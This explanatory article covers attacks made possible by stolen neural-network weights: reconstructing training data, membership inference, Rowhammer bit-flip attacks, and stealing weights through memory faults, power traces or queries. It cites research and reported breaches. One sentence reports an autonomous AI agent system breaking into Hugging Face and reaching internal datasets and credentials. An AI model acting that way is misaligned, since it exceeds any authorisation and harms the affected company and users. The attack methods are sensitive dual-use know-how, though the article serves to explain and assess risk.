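# What stolen neural network weights make possible: leaking training data and bit-flip attacks

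## What do a model's weights hold, and why would a thief want more than the model itself?

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the network's architecture, the fixed set of calculations that uses those numbers, they determine what it computes. Someone who steals the weights gets a working copy of the network, and can use it to recover information about the training data or to find the few stored bits that, if flipped, would ruin or steer the copy the owner still runs.

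Suppose a hospital has trained an image classifier to detect tumours in chest X-rays, and an intruder copies the file of weights. The thief might only want a free diagnostic tool, since good weights are expensive to produce. They take carefully chosen data, a great deal of computing and human expertise (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*). But the copy may also hold information about patients. The thief can try to recover X-rays that the hospital never released, or test whether a particular person's scan was in the training set. And because the hospital's server runs the same weights, the thief can use the copy to work out which weights to damage on the server so that the classifier starts to miss tumours.

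Hospitals guard their scans closely. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for large medical archives, in which outside researchers connect remotely to a secured space and train their models there. The scans stay in that space, but a trained model may leave. This protects patients only if the scans cannot be recovered from the model, an assumption that two papers dispute. Suhail and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, note that developers rely on it when they openly distribute models trained on private data, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that recover training data, find that model owners take it for granted.

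### How training sets the weights

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers to produce a score for each class. A standard layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights to every patch of the image, which picks out edges and textures. A fully connected layer, common at the end of a classifier, has a separate weight for each input-output pair.

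Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. Wen and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x), y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for a training image, $y$ for its correct label and $f_{\theta}(x)$ for the network's answer. To lower the loss, the training program calculates its gradient: a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A procedure called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass backwards through the layers. The program then moves every weight a small step against its slope, takes some more examples, and does the same again many thousands of times.

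One training step is easy to follow in a network with a single weight $w$. The network's answer to an input $x$ is $wx$, and its loss is $(wx - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer. With $w = 0.5$, $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the answer is 1 and the loss is 4. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2(wx - y)x = -8$. The step moves $w$ against the slope by 0.05 times the slope's size, which raises $w$ to 0.9. The answer is then 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44.

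The input $x$ is a factor in that slope, so the correction depends on the example. In a large network whose first layer is fully connected, each step of plain gradient descent similarly adds scaled copies of that step's images to a neuron's weights. The finished weights are therefore the random starting values plus a weighted sum of training images. A sum of thousands of X-rays doesn't look like any one of them, and deeper layers mix the information further. But because the data entered the weights by a known rule, a thief can try to work backwards from the weights to the data.

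Both of the thief's attacks use the same kind of calculation as training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. The earliest reconstruction attack in Wen and colleagues' review leaves the weights alone and changes an image, step by step, until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. A bit-flip attacker looks for changes to the weights that would raise the loss. These calculations use slopes computed at the network's real weights. Someone who can only query the network has to estimate those slopes or do without them.

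### How a computer stores them

A bit-flip attack acts on the stored form of a weight, so the format matters. Sixteen-bit floating point resembles scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign $s$, five hold the exponent $e$ and ten hold the fraction $f$, and together they stand for the number

$$(-1)^s \cdot 2^e \cdot (1.f)$$

This pattern can represent only finitely many numbers. It has no exact form for 0.1, and Qaiss and colleagues give the nearest value as 0.0999755859375. The gaps also widen as the numbers grow. The next value after 1 is 1.0009765625, while the next after 8 is 8.0078125. Changing the last fraction bit moves a weight only slightly, but changing an exponent bit can multiply it by thousands.

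Many deployed models use something coarser to save memory and time. Quantisation stores weights as low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers that share a scale factor. *T-BFA* (2020), a paper on targeted bit-flip attacks, sets the scale for each layer as

$$\Delta w = \frac{\max(W)}{2^{N-1} - 1}$$

where $W$ is the layer's original set of weights and $N$ the number of bits. With 8 bits the divisor is 127. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.1034 becomes the integer 21, which the network then treats as 0.105. The usual code for these integers, which *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) also assumes, is two's complement: the eight bits count for −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that 21 is 00010101. Here too some bits matter far more than others.

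Real quantised models mix number formats. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes schemes with a separate scale for each channel or block of weights, and notes that developers keep a few small groups of numbers at high precision, such as the biases of image classifiers and the normalisation weights of language models. In the six convolutional networks tested, 8-bit integers made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits. One of the six, the common image classifier ResNet18, has 11.2 million parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up about 11 megabytes, which is small enough to attach to an email. A bit-flip attacker hopes to find a handful of bits worth changing among those roughly 90 million.

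### What the thief knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer of an online service. One with white-box access knows all of the model's internals, and one with grey-box access knows only some of them, such as the architecture but not the weights.

Authors define these terms differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the training data in white-box knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so a thief who has the weights but has never seen the data is a grey-box attacker by its definitions. Wen and colleagues would call the same thief white-box, because their definition requires only the architecture, the weights and the gradients that follow from them. Work on bit flips generally uses the second definition but adds other assumptions. *T-BFA*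 assumes the attacker has some test data but no training data. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* assumes the attacker knows where each weight sits in the victim's memory and can flip any bit there precisely. A stolen file provides neither that knowledge nor that ability, so a "white-box" result can assume much more than a theft provides.

NIST regards an attacker's full knowledge of a system as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for worst-case testing. Stealing a model gives an attacker much of that knowledge. NIST notes that model theft "is often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", because attackers who know the weights and architecture can do things that outsiders cannot. If the copy is only approximate, how much they can still do depends on how they obtained it.

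### Two different harms

Recovering patients' X-rays from the stolen copy is a breach of confidentiality. NIST classifies it as a "privacy compromise", the unintended leakage of restricted information. Corrupting the classifier on the hospital's server is a breach of integrity, which NIST defines as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly and give predictions that suit the attacker. Targeted attacks, which produce outputs the attacker has chosen, fit this definition best. An untargeted attack, which lowers overall accuracy, could also count as what NIST calls an availability breakdown, since doctors can no longer get reliable answers from a classifier that does no better than chance.

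A thief with the hospital's weights can search them for training data entirely on their own computer. NIST lists query limits and monitoring as defences against people who steal a model by querying it, but these can't restrict or detect a search that sends the hospital no queries. The hospital may never learn that the search took place. The thief also has no need to hurry, because retiring the original model doesn't affect the stolen file.

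A bit-flip attacker can also plan in private but must then alter memory in someone else's machine. Abumandour and colleagues note that the attacker's list of target bits, calculated from the weights, becomes outdated once the owner trains the running model further.

### Four terms for leaked data

Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training examples, beyond general patterns. Wen and colleagues take over a measure from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which compares models trained with an example $i$ and models trained on the same data without it:

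$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{\text{with } i}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{\text{without } i}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

If models label an X-ray correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 40% of the time when it was not, its memorisation score is 0.55. A typical scan would score near zero, since models can learn to label it from hundreds of similar scans, while an unusual one can score high. NIST cites theoretical work by Feldman in which near-optimal accuracy requires some memorisation, so owners cannot simply eliminate it.

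Reconstruction means recovering training examples by solving for inputs that would explain the weights. Extraction means getting a model that generates text or images to output training examples it has memorised. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, makes a similar distinction, with reconstruction working from a model's internals and extraction from its outputs. But *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) counts extracting text from language models as a kind of reconstruction.

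Membership inference is the narrower task of deciding whether a given example was in a model's training data. The attacker already has a candidate, such as a scan of a known person, and needs only a yes or no answer. Reconstruction means producing the scan without a candidate to check, which Wen and colleagues describe as a search problem that is harder than membership inference. Confirming that someone's data was used can still harm them. In NIST's example of a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone took part amounts to knowing their diagnosis.

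### Faults in memory

A bit-flip attack changes a model's behaviour by inverting a small number of the stored bits that encode it. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) traces the technique to earlier attacks on cryptography, where an induced fault could break a cipher. Neural networks tolerate random damage fairly well. *DeepHammer* (2020) reports that flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 8-bit weights, reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. An attacker who can flip only a few bits therefore has to choose them well, and most published methods use the weights to calculate which ones to flip. The 2026 attack by Abumandour and colleagues is an exception because it needs the architecture but not the weights, and targets small groups of high-precision numbers in the model.

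The attacker also needs a way to flip the bits. While a model runs, its weights sit in DRAM, the computer's working memory, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and because charge leaks away, the memory has to refresh each row at intervals. Rowhammer is a fault in which repeated access to one row makes nearby rows leak faster, until some of their cells lose so much charge between refreshes that their bits flip. The attacker's program can therefore flip bits in the victim's part of memory without accessing that part. It can't flip every bit, because only scattered cells are weak enough, and their positions differ from one chip to the next.

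NIST's definition of a Rowhammer attack requires co-location, which means that the attacker's program runs on the same physical machine or processor as the victim's model, although the program needs no special privileges. On a shared cloud server, the program might belong to another customer. A hospital that keeps its classifier on its own machine, and lets nobody else run code there, is much less exposed to this attack.

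Error-correcting code (ECC) is another obstacle. It stores extra bits that let memory correct small errors and detect some larger ones, so a single flip in a protected word is usually corrected before it does harm. Several flips close together can defeat it. According to a security notice from OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, ECC stopped two earlier Rowhammer attacks on the memory of graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, but a newer attack named GPUThor causes enough flips at once to overwhelm it. Researchers demonstrated these attacks, and Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has reported Rowhammer in the wild.

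## How are weights stolen, and how good is the stolen copy?

The most direct theft is to copy the model file, which gives the thief every weight exactly. An intruder who logs in with a hospital engineer's password can download the tumour classifier like any other file. A thief who can't reach the file has to get the weights indirectly, by reading them from a running machine's memory, measuring the power its chip draws or the electromagnetic waves it gives off, or calculating them from the model's answers to chosen inputs. In most published experiments, these indirect methods have recovered only some of the weights exactly, or produced an approximate copy of the whole model.

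Even a perfect copy of the file may differ from the model in use. If the hospital trains in 16-bit floating point and converts the weights to 8-bit integers for its server, a thief with the 16-bit file doesn't have the bits in the server's memory. The rule for setting the conversion scale in *T-BFA* depends only on the weights, so a thief who knew that the hospital used it could repeat the conversion. If the hospital used a more elaborate scheme, the thief would need to know more about its software.

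### Calculating weights from a model's answers

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As an input to such a network rises, the output follows straight lines, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, and these bends give information about the weights. Suppose a network has a single neuron, and its output stays at zero until the input $x$ reaches 2, then rises by 3 for each further unit. The neuron must be computing $\text{ReLU}(3x - 6)$, so its weight is 3 and its bias is −6.

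In deeper networks the bends of many neurons overlap. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues noted in *DeepSteal* (2021) that earlier attempts had failed on networks with more than two layers. Newer methods can handle more layers, but Qaiss and colleagues point out that they need high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on small or simple networks. A 2026 method combines queries with electromagnetic measurements that reveal which neurons are switched on, and this extends the approach to networks that aren't fully connected.

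Even a complete solution from queries shows only what a network computes, not which of many equivalent sets of weights its owner stored. For example, if a second layer multiplies the neuron's output by another weight, $3 \times \text{ReLU}(x - 2)$ gives exactly the same answers as $1 \times \text{ReLU}(3x - 6)$. Two neurons in the same layer can also swap places, along with their connections, without changing any answer.

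### Why a distilled model is not a copy of the weights

Distillation also starts from a model's answers. The distiller sends the model many inputs and trains a separate model to imitate the outputs, without trying to solve for the original model's weights. US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) reports that the alleged campaigns involved millions of exchanges. The Chinese embassy in Washington had dismissed similar accusations in April as "baseless allegations".

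Distillation doesn't give the distiller the original model's weights, although US officials describe it as theft. The imitating model starts with its own weights, often fewer than the original has, and training adjusts them until its answers resemble the original's. Since many sets of weights give the same answers, this training doesn't pull the imitator's weights towards the original's.

The copy's answers may only partly match the original's. In an April 2026 cable, reported in The Straits Times' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, the State Department claimed that distilled models can look comparable on select benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". The cable was meant to warn other governments against such models, so it is not neutral evidence.

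A rival's distilled copy of the hospital's classifier might detect tumours almost as well as the original. But the copy's 4,000th weight would have no connection with the original's 4,000th weight, so a list of bits to flip in one model would be useless against the other.

### Reading weights from memory

In *DeepSteal*, the attacker recovers some of the weights' bits from memory and fills in the rest by training. The attack uses Rowhammer without altering the victim's data. Whether a weak memory cell flips depends partly on the bits stored near it, so a program on the same machine can infer the victim's bits by watching for flips in its own memory.

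Rakin and colleagues tested this on a desktop processor with DDR3, an older generation of memory, against models with 8-bit weights. They assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and has up to 10% of the labelled training data, but can't see the victim's outputs. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, they gave the attacker 4,096 of the 50,000 training images. Against ResNet-18, about 4,000 rounds of the attack recovered more than 90% of the weights' top bits in almost every layer, and recovered 55% to 63% of the weights completely. This took about 10 days when the attacker concentrated on top bits and 17 days when collecting all bits.

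Top bits are the most useful because they narrow a weight's range fastest. Take a weight stored as 21, or 00010101. The first bit places it between 0 and 127, the next two narrow this to between 0 and 31, and the fourth to between 16 and 31. The attacker then trains a substitute model with the victim's architecture. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed, partly known weights stay within their ranges, and unknown weights start at random. For the partly known weights, the training loss has an extra term:

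$$\min_{W} \; \mathcal{L}(f_W(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert W^l - W^l_{\text{mean}} \rVert$$

Here $W^l$ stands for the weights in layer $l$, $W^l_{\text{mean}}$ for the midpoints of their possible ranges, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the pull towards those midpoints. The midpoint for the example weight is 23.5.

Rakin and colleagues measured each substitute's accuracy on new images. They also used each substitute to calculate adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes designed to make a classifier err, and fed these to the victim. The table compares a substitute trained with no stolen bits, one trained with all the usable bits, and the victim's real weights. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

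| Victim and dataset | Model accuracy: no stolen bits / stolen bits / real weights | Victim's accuracy on adversarial inputs: no stolen bits / stolen bits / real weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72.7% / 89.2% / 93.2% | 62.6% / 1.9% / 0.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 84.7% / 90.0% | 62.1% / 17.2% / 4.6% |
| ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | 32.8% / 59.8% / 69.7% | 42.7% / 6.6% / 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 98.7% / 99.6% / 99.1% | 68.3% / 43.5% / 4.3% |

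The paper's headline figure of more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from a separate comparison with other methods, where ResNet-18 reached 90.0% and a wider network 90.4%. MixMatch, a training method that uses no stolen bits, reached 93.2% on the wider network. The traffic-sign results are stronger evidence that accuracy is a poor way to judge a copy, since two models can agree on nearly every ordinary image and still differ greatly inside. A substitute trained without any stolen bits was almost as accurate as the victim, but its adversarial inputs were far less effective than those calculated from the real weights.

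Other ways of reading a running model could give a more complete copy. Rakin and colleagues mention an attack that recovered a whole model by recording unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the link between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. A newer Rowhammer attack on graphics processors can give an attacker full control of a machine, and the attacker could then read the weights directly.

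### Measuring power

Some companies install their models in cameras, drones and cars, where a customer can't open the weights file but can attach measuring equipment to the chip. A chip's power use depends partly on how many stored bits change at each step. When it computes a layer, it builds up a running sum, adding one product at a time:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$$

The attacker feeds in known inputs and records the power drawn for each one, called a trace. For every possible value of the next weight $w_i$, the attacker predicts how many bits would change at that step on each input. The attacker picks the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces, then moves on to the next weight. The weights must be recovered in order, because predicting the sums in a later layer requires the weights of the earlier ones.

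This technique came from attacks on ciphers, and Qaiss and colleagues tested how well it works on trained networks. They simulated the traces, at first without noise, so the attacker had perfect measurements. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the key of AES, a standard cipher. But 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

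An approximate copy took far fewer traces. With 5,000, the attacker obtained a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original. VGG-11, which has 11 layers, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the study's count, even 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights seemed to matter little.

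Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difficulty to differences between networks and ciphers. A cipher is designed to make its data look random, but a classifier reduces many different pictures to a few answers. Its data therefore becomes less varied as it passes through the layers, leaving the attacker fewer distinct values to tell candidate weights apart. A weight that is only multiplied by zero leaves no trace in the power consumption. Feeding the network real pictures instead of random pixels helped because it kept the data in the deeper layers more varied.

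Rounding causes the other problem. A slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong product, but the difference can disappear when the chip adds the product to a much larger sum. A wrong guess at a cipher key is easier to spot, because a small change to the key soon scrambles the whole calculation. If the running sum is 8 in 16-bit floating point, adding either 0.1000 or 0.1001 gives 8.1015625 after rounding, so an attacker can't tell the two apart from the traces. Neighbouring candidates gave identical results on about half of the inputs for the second weight in a sum, and on nearly all inputs for the last weights in long sums.

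Noise makes the attack far harder. A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000, and doubling the noise raised the number to about 400,000. To estimate a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it matched BarraCUDA, an earlier attack that measured the electromagnetic emissions of a real graphics processor. At that level, the attack used 12.24 million traces and recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.7% of the second-layer weights in EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier.

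The simulation that matched BarraCUDA recovered about 86% of the first layer, but its attacker had two advantages that a real thief would lack, a network with random weights and the correct values of all earlier weights. The study's noise figure is an estimate from one earlier experiment. Better equipment might lower it, although Qaiss and colleagues doubt that equipment alone would make full recovery practical. They also leave open whether models that use integers are easier to copy, which matters here because most of the bit-flip research targets models with 8-bit integer weights.

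### How exact a copy does each attack need?

Approximate copies work because many small errors don't affect a network's output. ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, so it removes an error when the wrong and right values are both negative, and rounding removes other differences. This helps a thief who only wants a free classifier. It also helps one who wants to make adversarial inputs, which require only that the copy and the victim make similar mistakes. Rakin and colleagues and Qaiss and colleagues both found that recovering more of the victim's weights made these inputs more effective. Neither group tested whether an approximate copy can locate bits to flip or reveal training data.

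An attacker choosing which bits to flip needs the position of each weight as well as its value. A copy made from memory or power measurements keeps every weight in its original place, so the attacker can at least specify a bit in the victim's model, but predicting the effect of flipping it also requires knowing whether it is currently 0 or 1. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight subtracts 128 from the stored integer if the bit was 0 and adds 128 if it was 1, so an error in the copy of that bit would reverse the predicted effect.

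*DeepSteal* recovers most top bits exactly, which gives an attacker many candidate bits to flip. The attacker's estimate of the damage would still depend on gradients calculated partly from guessed weights. With power analysis, rounding errors mostly replace a weight with a neighbouring value, which tends to differ in the least important bits. The attack can also get a sign wrong. Some copies of the eight-layer network had one set of final-layer weights inverted and consistently misclassified one of the ten classes, but a few labelled images were enough to find and correct this. An approximate copy may well be good enough to locate damaging bits, and some bit-flip attacks work from partial weights.

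Recovering training data probably requires a closer match. One X-ray usually contributes little to the finished weights, and a rounding error or a wrong guess could erase that contribution. In a substitute model, the attacker fills in the missing weights by training on other images, so a search of the model could turn up those images instead of the hospital's. The problem is worse for a distilled model, which could reveal a private scan only if the original model's answers carried information about that scan.

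### Known thefts

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, whereas many cases of distillation have been reported, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from autumn 2026 on a congressman's letters about weight theft. Thefts may be rare, or companies may fail to notice them or keep quiet about them.

In early October 2026, intruders used stolen internal credentials to enter the systems of Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. On 24 October, after a breach at an outside cloud provider, they reached Fireworks AI's development machines. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the company's notice of 9 November, the intruders gained access to unfinished model weights and fragments of datasets belonging to a small number of customers.

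Other accounts differ on the details. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the hackers accessed "partially created" models in the first breach, while the Russian business site Инк lists weights in its account of the second. Greig's (2026) *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". Access also doesn't prove that the intruders kept a complete, usable model. Fireworks linked the breaches to a type of crime in which hackers take over a company's access to language models and resell it, so the intruders may not have been after the weights.

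A breach at a company that hosts models doesn't necessarily expose any weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke in and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, whose weights anyone can already download.

The unfinished weights from Fireworks would be more useful for leaking training data than for bit-flip attacks. They could hold traces of any example the model had already trained on, but further training by the customer would make a list of target bits outdated. The intruders may not have needed the weights to obtain private data. Инк reports that Uber, one of the affected customers, was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their personal details had been stolen.

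## Can training examples be reconstructed from the weights of an image classifier?

Researchers have recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small classifiers, most convincingly when the training set held a few hundred pictures. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues believed they were the first to do this, in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). Their method requires the network's weights but no similar data. Later papers question how reliable its results are, because very different sets of images can be consistent with the same weights.

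### The equation behind the attack

Consider a classifier with two classes, "tumour" and "no tumour", labelled +1 and −1. The network turns an image $x$ into a single number $\Phi(\theta; x)$, whose sign is its answer. Multiplying that number by the correct label $y$ gives a score $q$, which is positive when the answer is right. A common loss for such networks is

$$\ell(q) = \log(1 + e^{-q})$$

This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps raising the scores even after the network labels every image correctly. Each step adds a multiple of $y_i \nabla \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ to the weights for every training image, where $\nabla \Phi$ lists the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight. The multiple is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{q_i})$, so it shrinks quickly as the score rises. It is about 147 times as large for an image with a score of 5 as for one with a score of 10. If the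 weights grow until both scores double, the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, nearly all of the change comes from the images with the lowest scores, which lie "on the margin", closest to the boundary between the classes.

Haim and colleagues rely on a theorem, proved in two earlier papers, about homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Most ReLU networks qualify if they have no biases after the first layer and no shortcuts that carry data past a layer. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and a network that comes to label every training image correctly. The weights then keep growing, but their proportions settle down. In the limit, after rescaling, they meet the standard conditions for a solution to this problem:

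$$\min_{\theta} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every } i$$

In words, the problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1. The usual way to solve it is to attach a multiplier $\lambda_i \geq 0$ to each image's condition and set the slopes of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 - \sum_i \lambda_i (y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) - 1)$ to zero. The result is

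$$\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, y_i \nabla \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

The multiplier is zero for any image that scores above 1, so only images on the margin contribute to the sum.

This equation is much more useful to a thief than the history of the training run, because every slope in it depends only on the images and the final weights, which the thief has. During training, the slopes change at every step, and the thief has no record of them. The random starting values don't appear in the equation because the weights have grown so large that the starting values are negligible by comparison.

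### Solving for the images

The attacker starts with $m$ candidate images made of random noise, labels half of them +1 and half −1, and gives each a multiplier. The attacker then adjusts the pixels and multipliers together, step by step, to lower

$$\alpha_1 \Big\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i y_i \nabla \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(-\lambda_i, 0) + \alpha_3 L_{\text{prior}}$$

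The first term measures how badly the candidates explain the weights, and the second penalises negative multipliers. The third can include anything the attacker already knows about the data. For images, Haim and colleagues used it to penalise pixel values outside −1 to 1. The constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ balance the terms. The attacker needs only an upper limit on the size of the training set, because surplus candidates can take a multiplier of zero or duplicate other candidates.

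In a trial with 20 training points on a circle, this search recovered all 20, with some noise. The older approach, which looks for inputs that push the network's output to an extreme, found seven.

Haim and colleagues then trained networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and odd from even digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals. The main networks had three fully connected layers, with 1,000 neurons in each of the two hidden layers. For networks trained on 500 images, the paper shows the 45 best reconstructions from each dataset, which are noisy but closely resemble real training images. It gives the total only as "dozens". Displaying the first layer's weights as pictures reveals far less, since the weights of no more than three or four of the 1,000 neurons resembled a training image.

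The searches take little computing time. Each took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so 100 searches with different settings took roughly 50 hours. They produced 100,000 candidate images for a network trained on 500 images. But to find the good candidates, Haim and colleagues compared them with the real training images, which a thief doesn't have.

They also trained the networks in ways that suited the theory, starting the first layer from unusually small weights and making a million passes over the data. Reconstructions were worse with ordinary starting weights, even for networks trained on only 10 or 50 images. Other changes mattered less. The attack still worked after only 10,000 passes, on a network trained in small batches, and on one with biases in every hidden layer. It also worked on a digit classifier that still mislabelled some of its training images, so a thief may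 not need the finished weights. Convolutional networks proved harder, and Haim and colleagues left them for later research. This is a serious gap for medical imaging, where such networks are common.

Larger training sets also made reconstruction harder. The equation gives one condition per weight, while each CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072 unknown pixel values. The main network has about 4.07 million weights and biases, which gives the following ratios.

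| Training images | Accuracy on new images | Weights per unknown pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 26.5 |
| 100 | 74% | 13.3 |
| 500 | 78% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 79% | 1.3 |

The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. In a hospital's classifier, those would be the scans hardest for the network to classify, so patients with unusual scans might face a higher risk of having them reconstructed.

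### More classes and pretrained networks

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Buzaglo and colleagues extended the attack to classifiers with several classes and to other loss functions, and that Oz and colleagues extended it to larger pretrained models. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) reports that in Buzaglo and colleagues' experiments, reconstructions got worse with more training images and better with more neurons per layer.

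Pretrained models matter because a hospital with only a few hundred scans would probably not train a network from scratch. It would download a public network and train it further on its own scans, which is called transfer learning or fine-tuning. This favours the attacker because it combines a large network with a small private dataset.

Fine-tuning may help the thief in another way. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, search for images that explain the change in the weights during training, $\Delta\theta$, instead of the final weights. For a network $f$ trained with a squared-error loss, they minimise

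$$\Big\lVert \Delta\theta - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \nabla f(x_i, \theta_{\text{final}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

where each $\alpha_i$ is a coefficient to be found along with the images. The attacker needs the starting weights to calculate $\Delta\theta$. The owner of a network trained from scratch may never have saved them, but anyone can download the starting weights of a fine-tuned public model.

### Two datasets that give the same weights

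Solving the equation may not recover the real data, as a very simple network shows. Suppose the network has two inputs and no hidden layer, so its output is $\theta \cdot x$, the sum of each input times its weight. The slope of the output with respect to the weights is then $x$, and the equation becomes $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$.

Let the stolen weights be $(1, 0)$, and let the real training data be $(1, 0)$ labelled +1 and $(-1, 0)$ labelled −1. With both multipliers equal to ½, the data explain the weights exactly:

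$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 0) = (1, 0)$$

But $(1, 3)$ labelled +1 and $(-1, 3)$ labelled −1 explain them equally well:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 3) - \tfrac{1}{2}(-1, 3) = (1, 0)$$

All four points score exactly 1, so both datasets meet every condition of the theorem. A developer who trained on either one would get weights in the same proportions. The second coordinate is the same for both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart and it cancels out of the sum, which means any other number could replace the 3.

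The thief needs more information to choose between the datasets. If the inputs are pixels that must lie between −1 and 1, a value of 3 is impossible, but 0.5 is still allowed. If the thief instead knows that the developer scaled every input to length 1, they can exclude $(1, 3)$, whose length is about 3.16. They can't exclude the pair $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which accounts for the weights when both multipliers are 5/6. Those two points score 0.6, so a thief who also knew that the lowest score was 1 could exclude them, leaving only the real data. The thief doesn't know a real network's lowest score in advance, so Haim and colleagues left it out of their search.

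### How wrong a reconstruction can be

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that two-layer ReLU networks have the same problem. It constructs false datasets by splitting and merging real examples. Splitting replaces an image $x$ with two images on opposite sides of it and divides its multiplier between them. As long as the same neurons stay switched on, the slopes change in proportion to the change in the image, so the two changes cancel and the sum stays the same. In the simple network, $(1, 0)$ can split into $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, each with a multiplier of ¼. Merging does the reverse, combining two images of the same class into a weighted average.

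An attacker can normally change an image only until some neuron switches on or off. In the limit that the theorem describes, each first-layer neuron's weights are a sum of training images. If one corner pixel is zero in every training image, each first-layer weight for that pixel is therefore zero too, and the attacker can give the pixel any value without switching a neuron. Refael and colleagues use directions like this, which no training image uses, to prove that false datasets can be arbitrarily far from the real one. For any distance, some false dataset explains the weights perfectly even though every point in it is further than that from every real image. If the training images use a direction only slightly, the false images can still move along it, but only by a limited amount.

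Refael and colleagues also conclude that longer training should make a network safer, since a closer fit to the equation allows more splitting. Haim and colleagues, however, observed that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two findings are compatible because the proof covers which false solutions exist, but not which solution a search will reach. A search that starts with realistic pixel values may end near the real images even when countless false ones exist.

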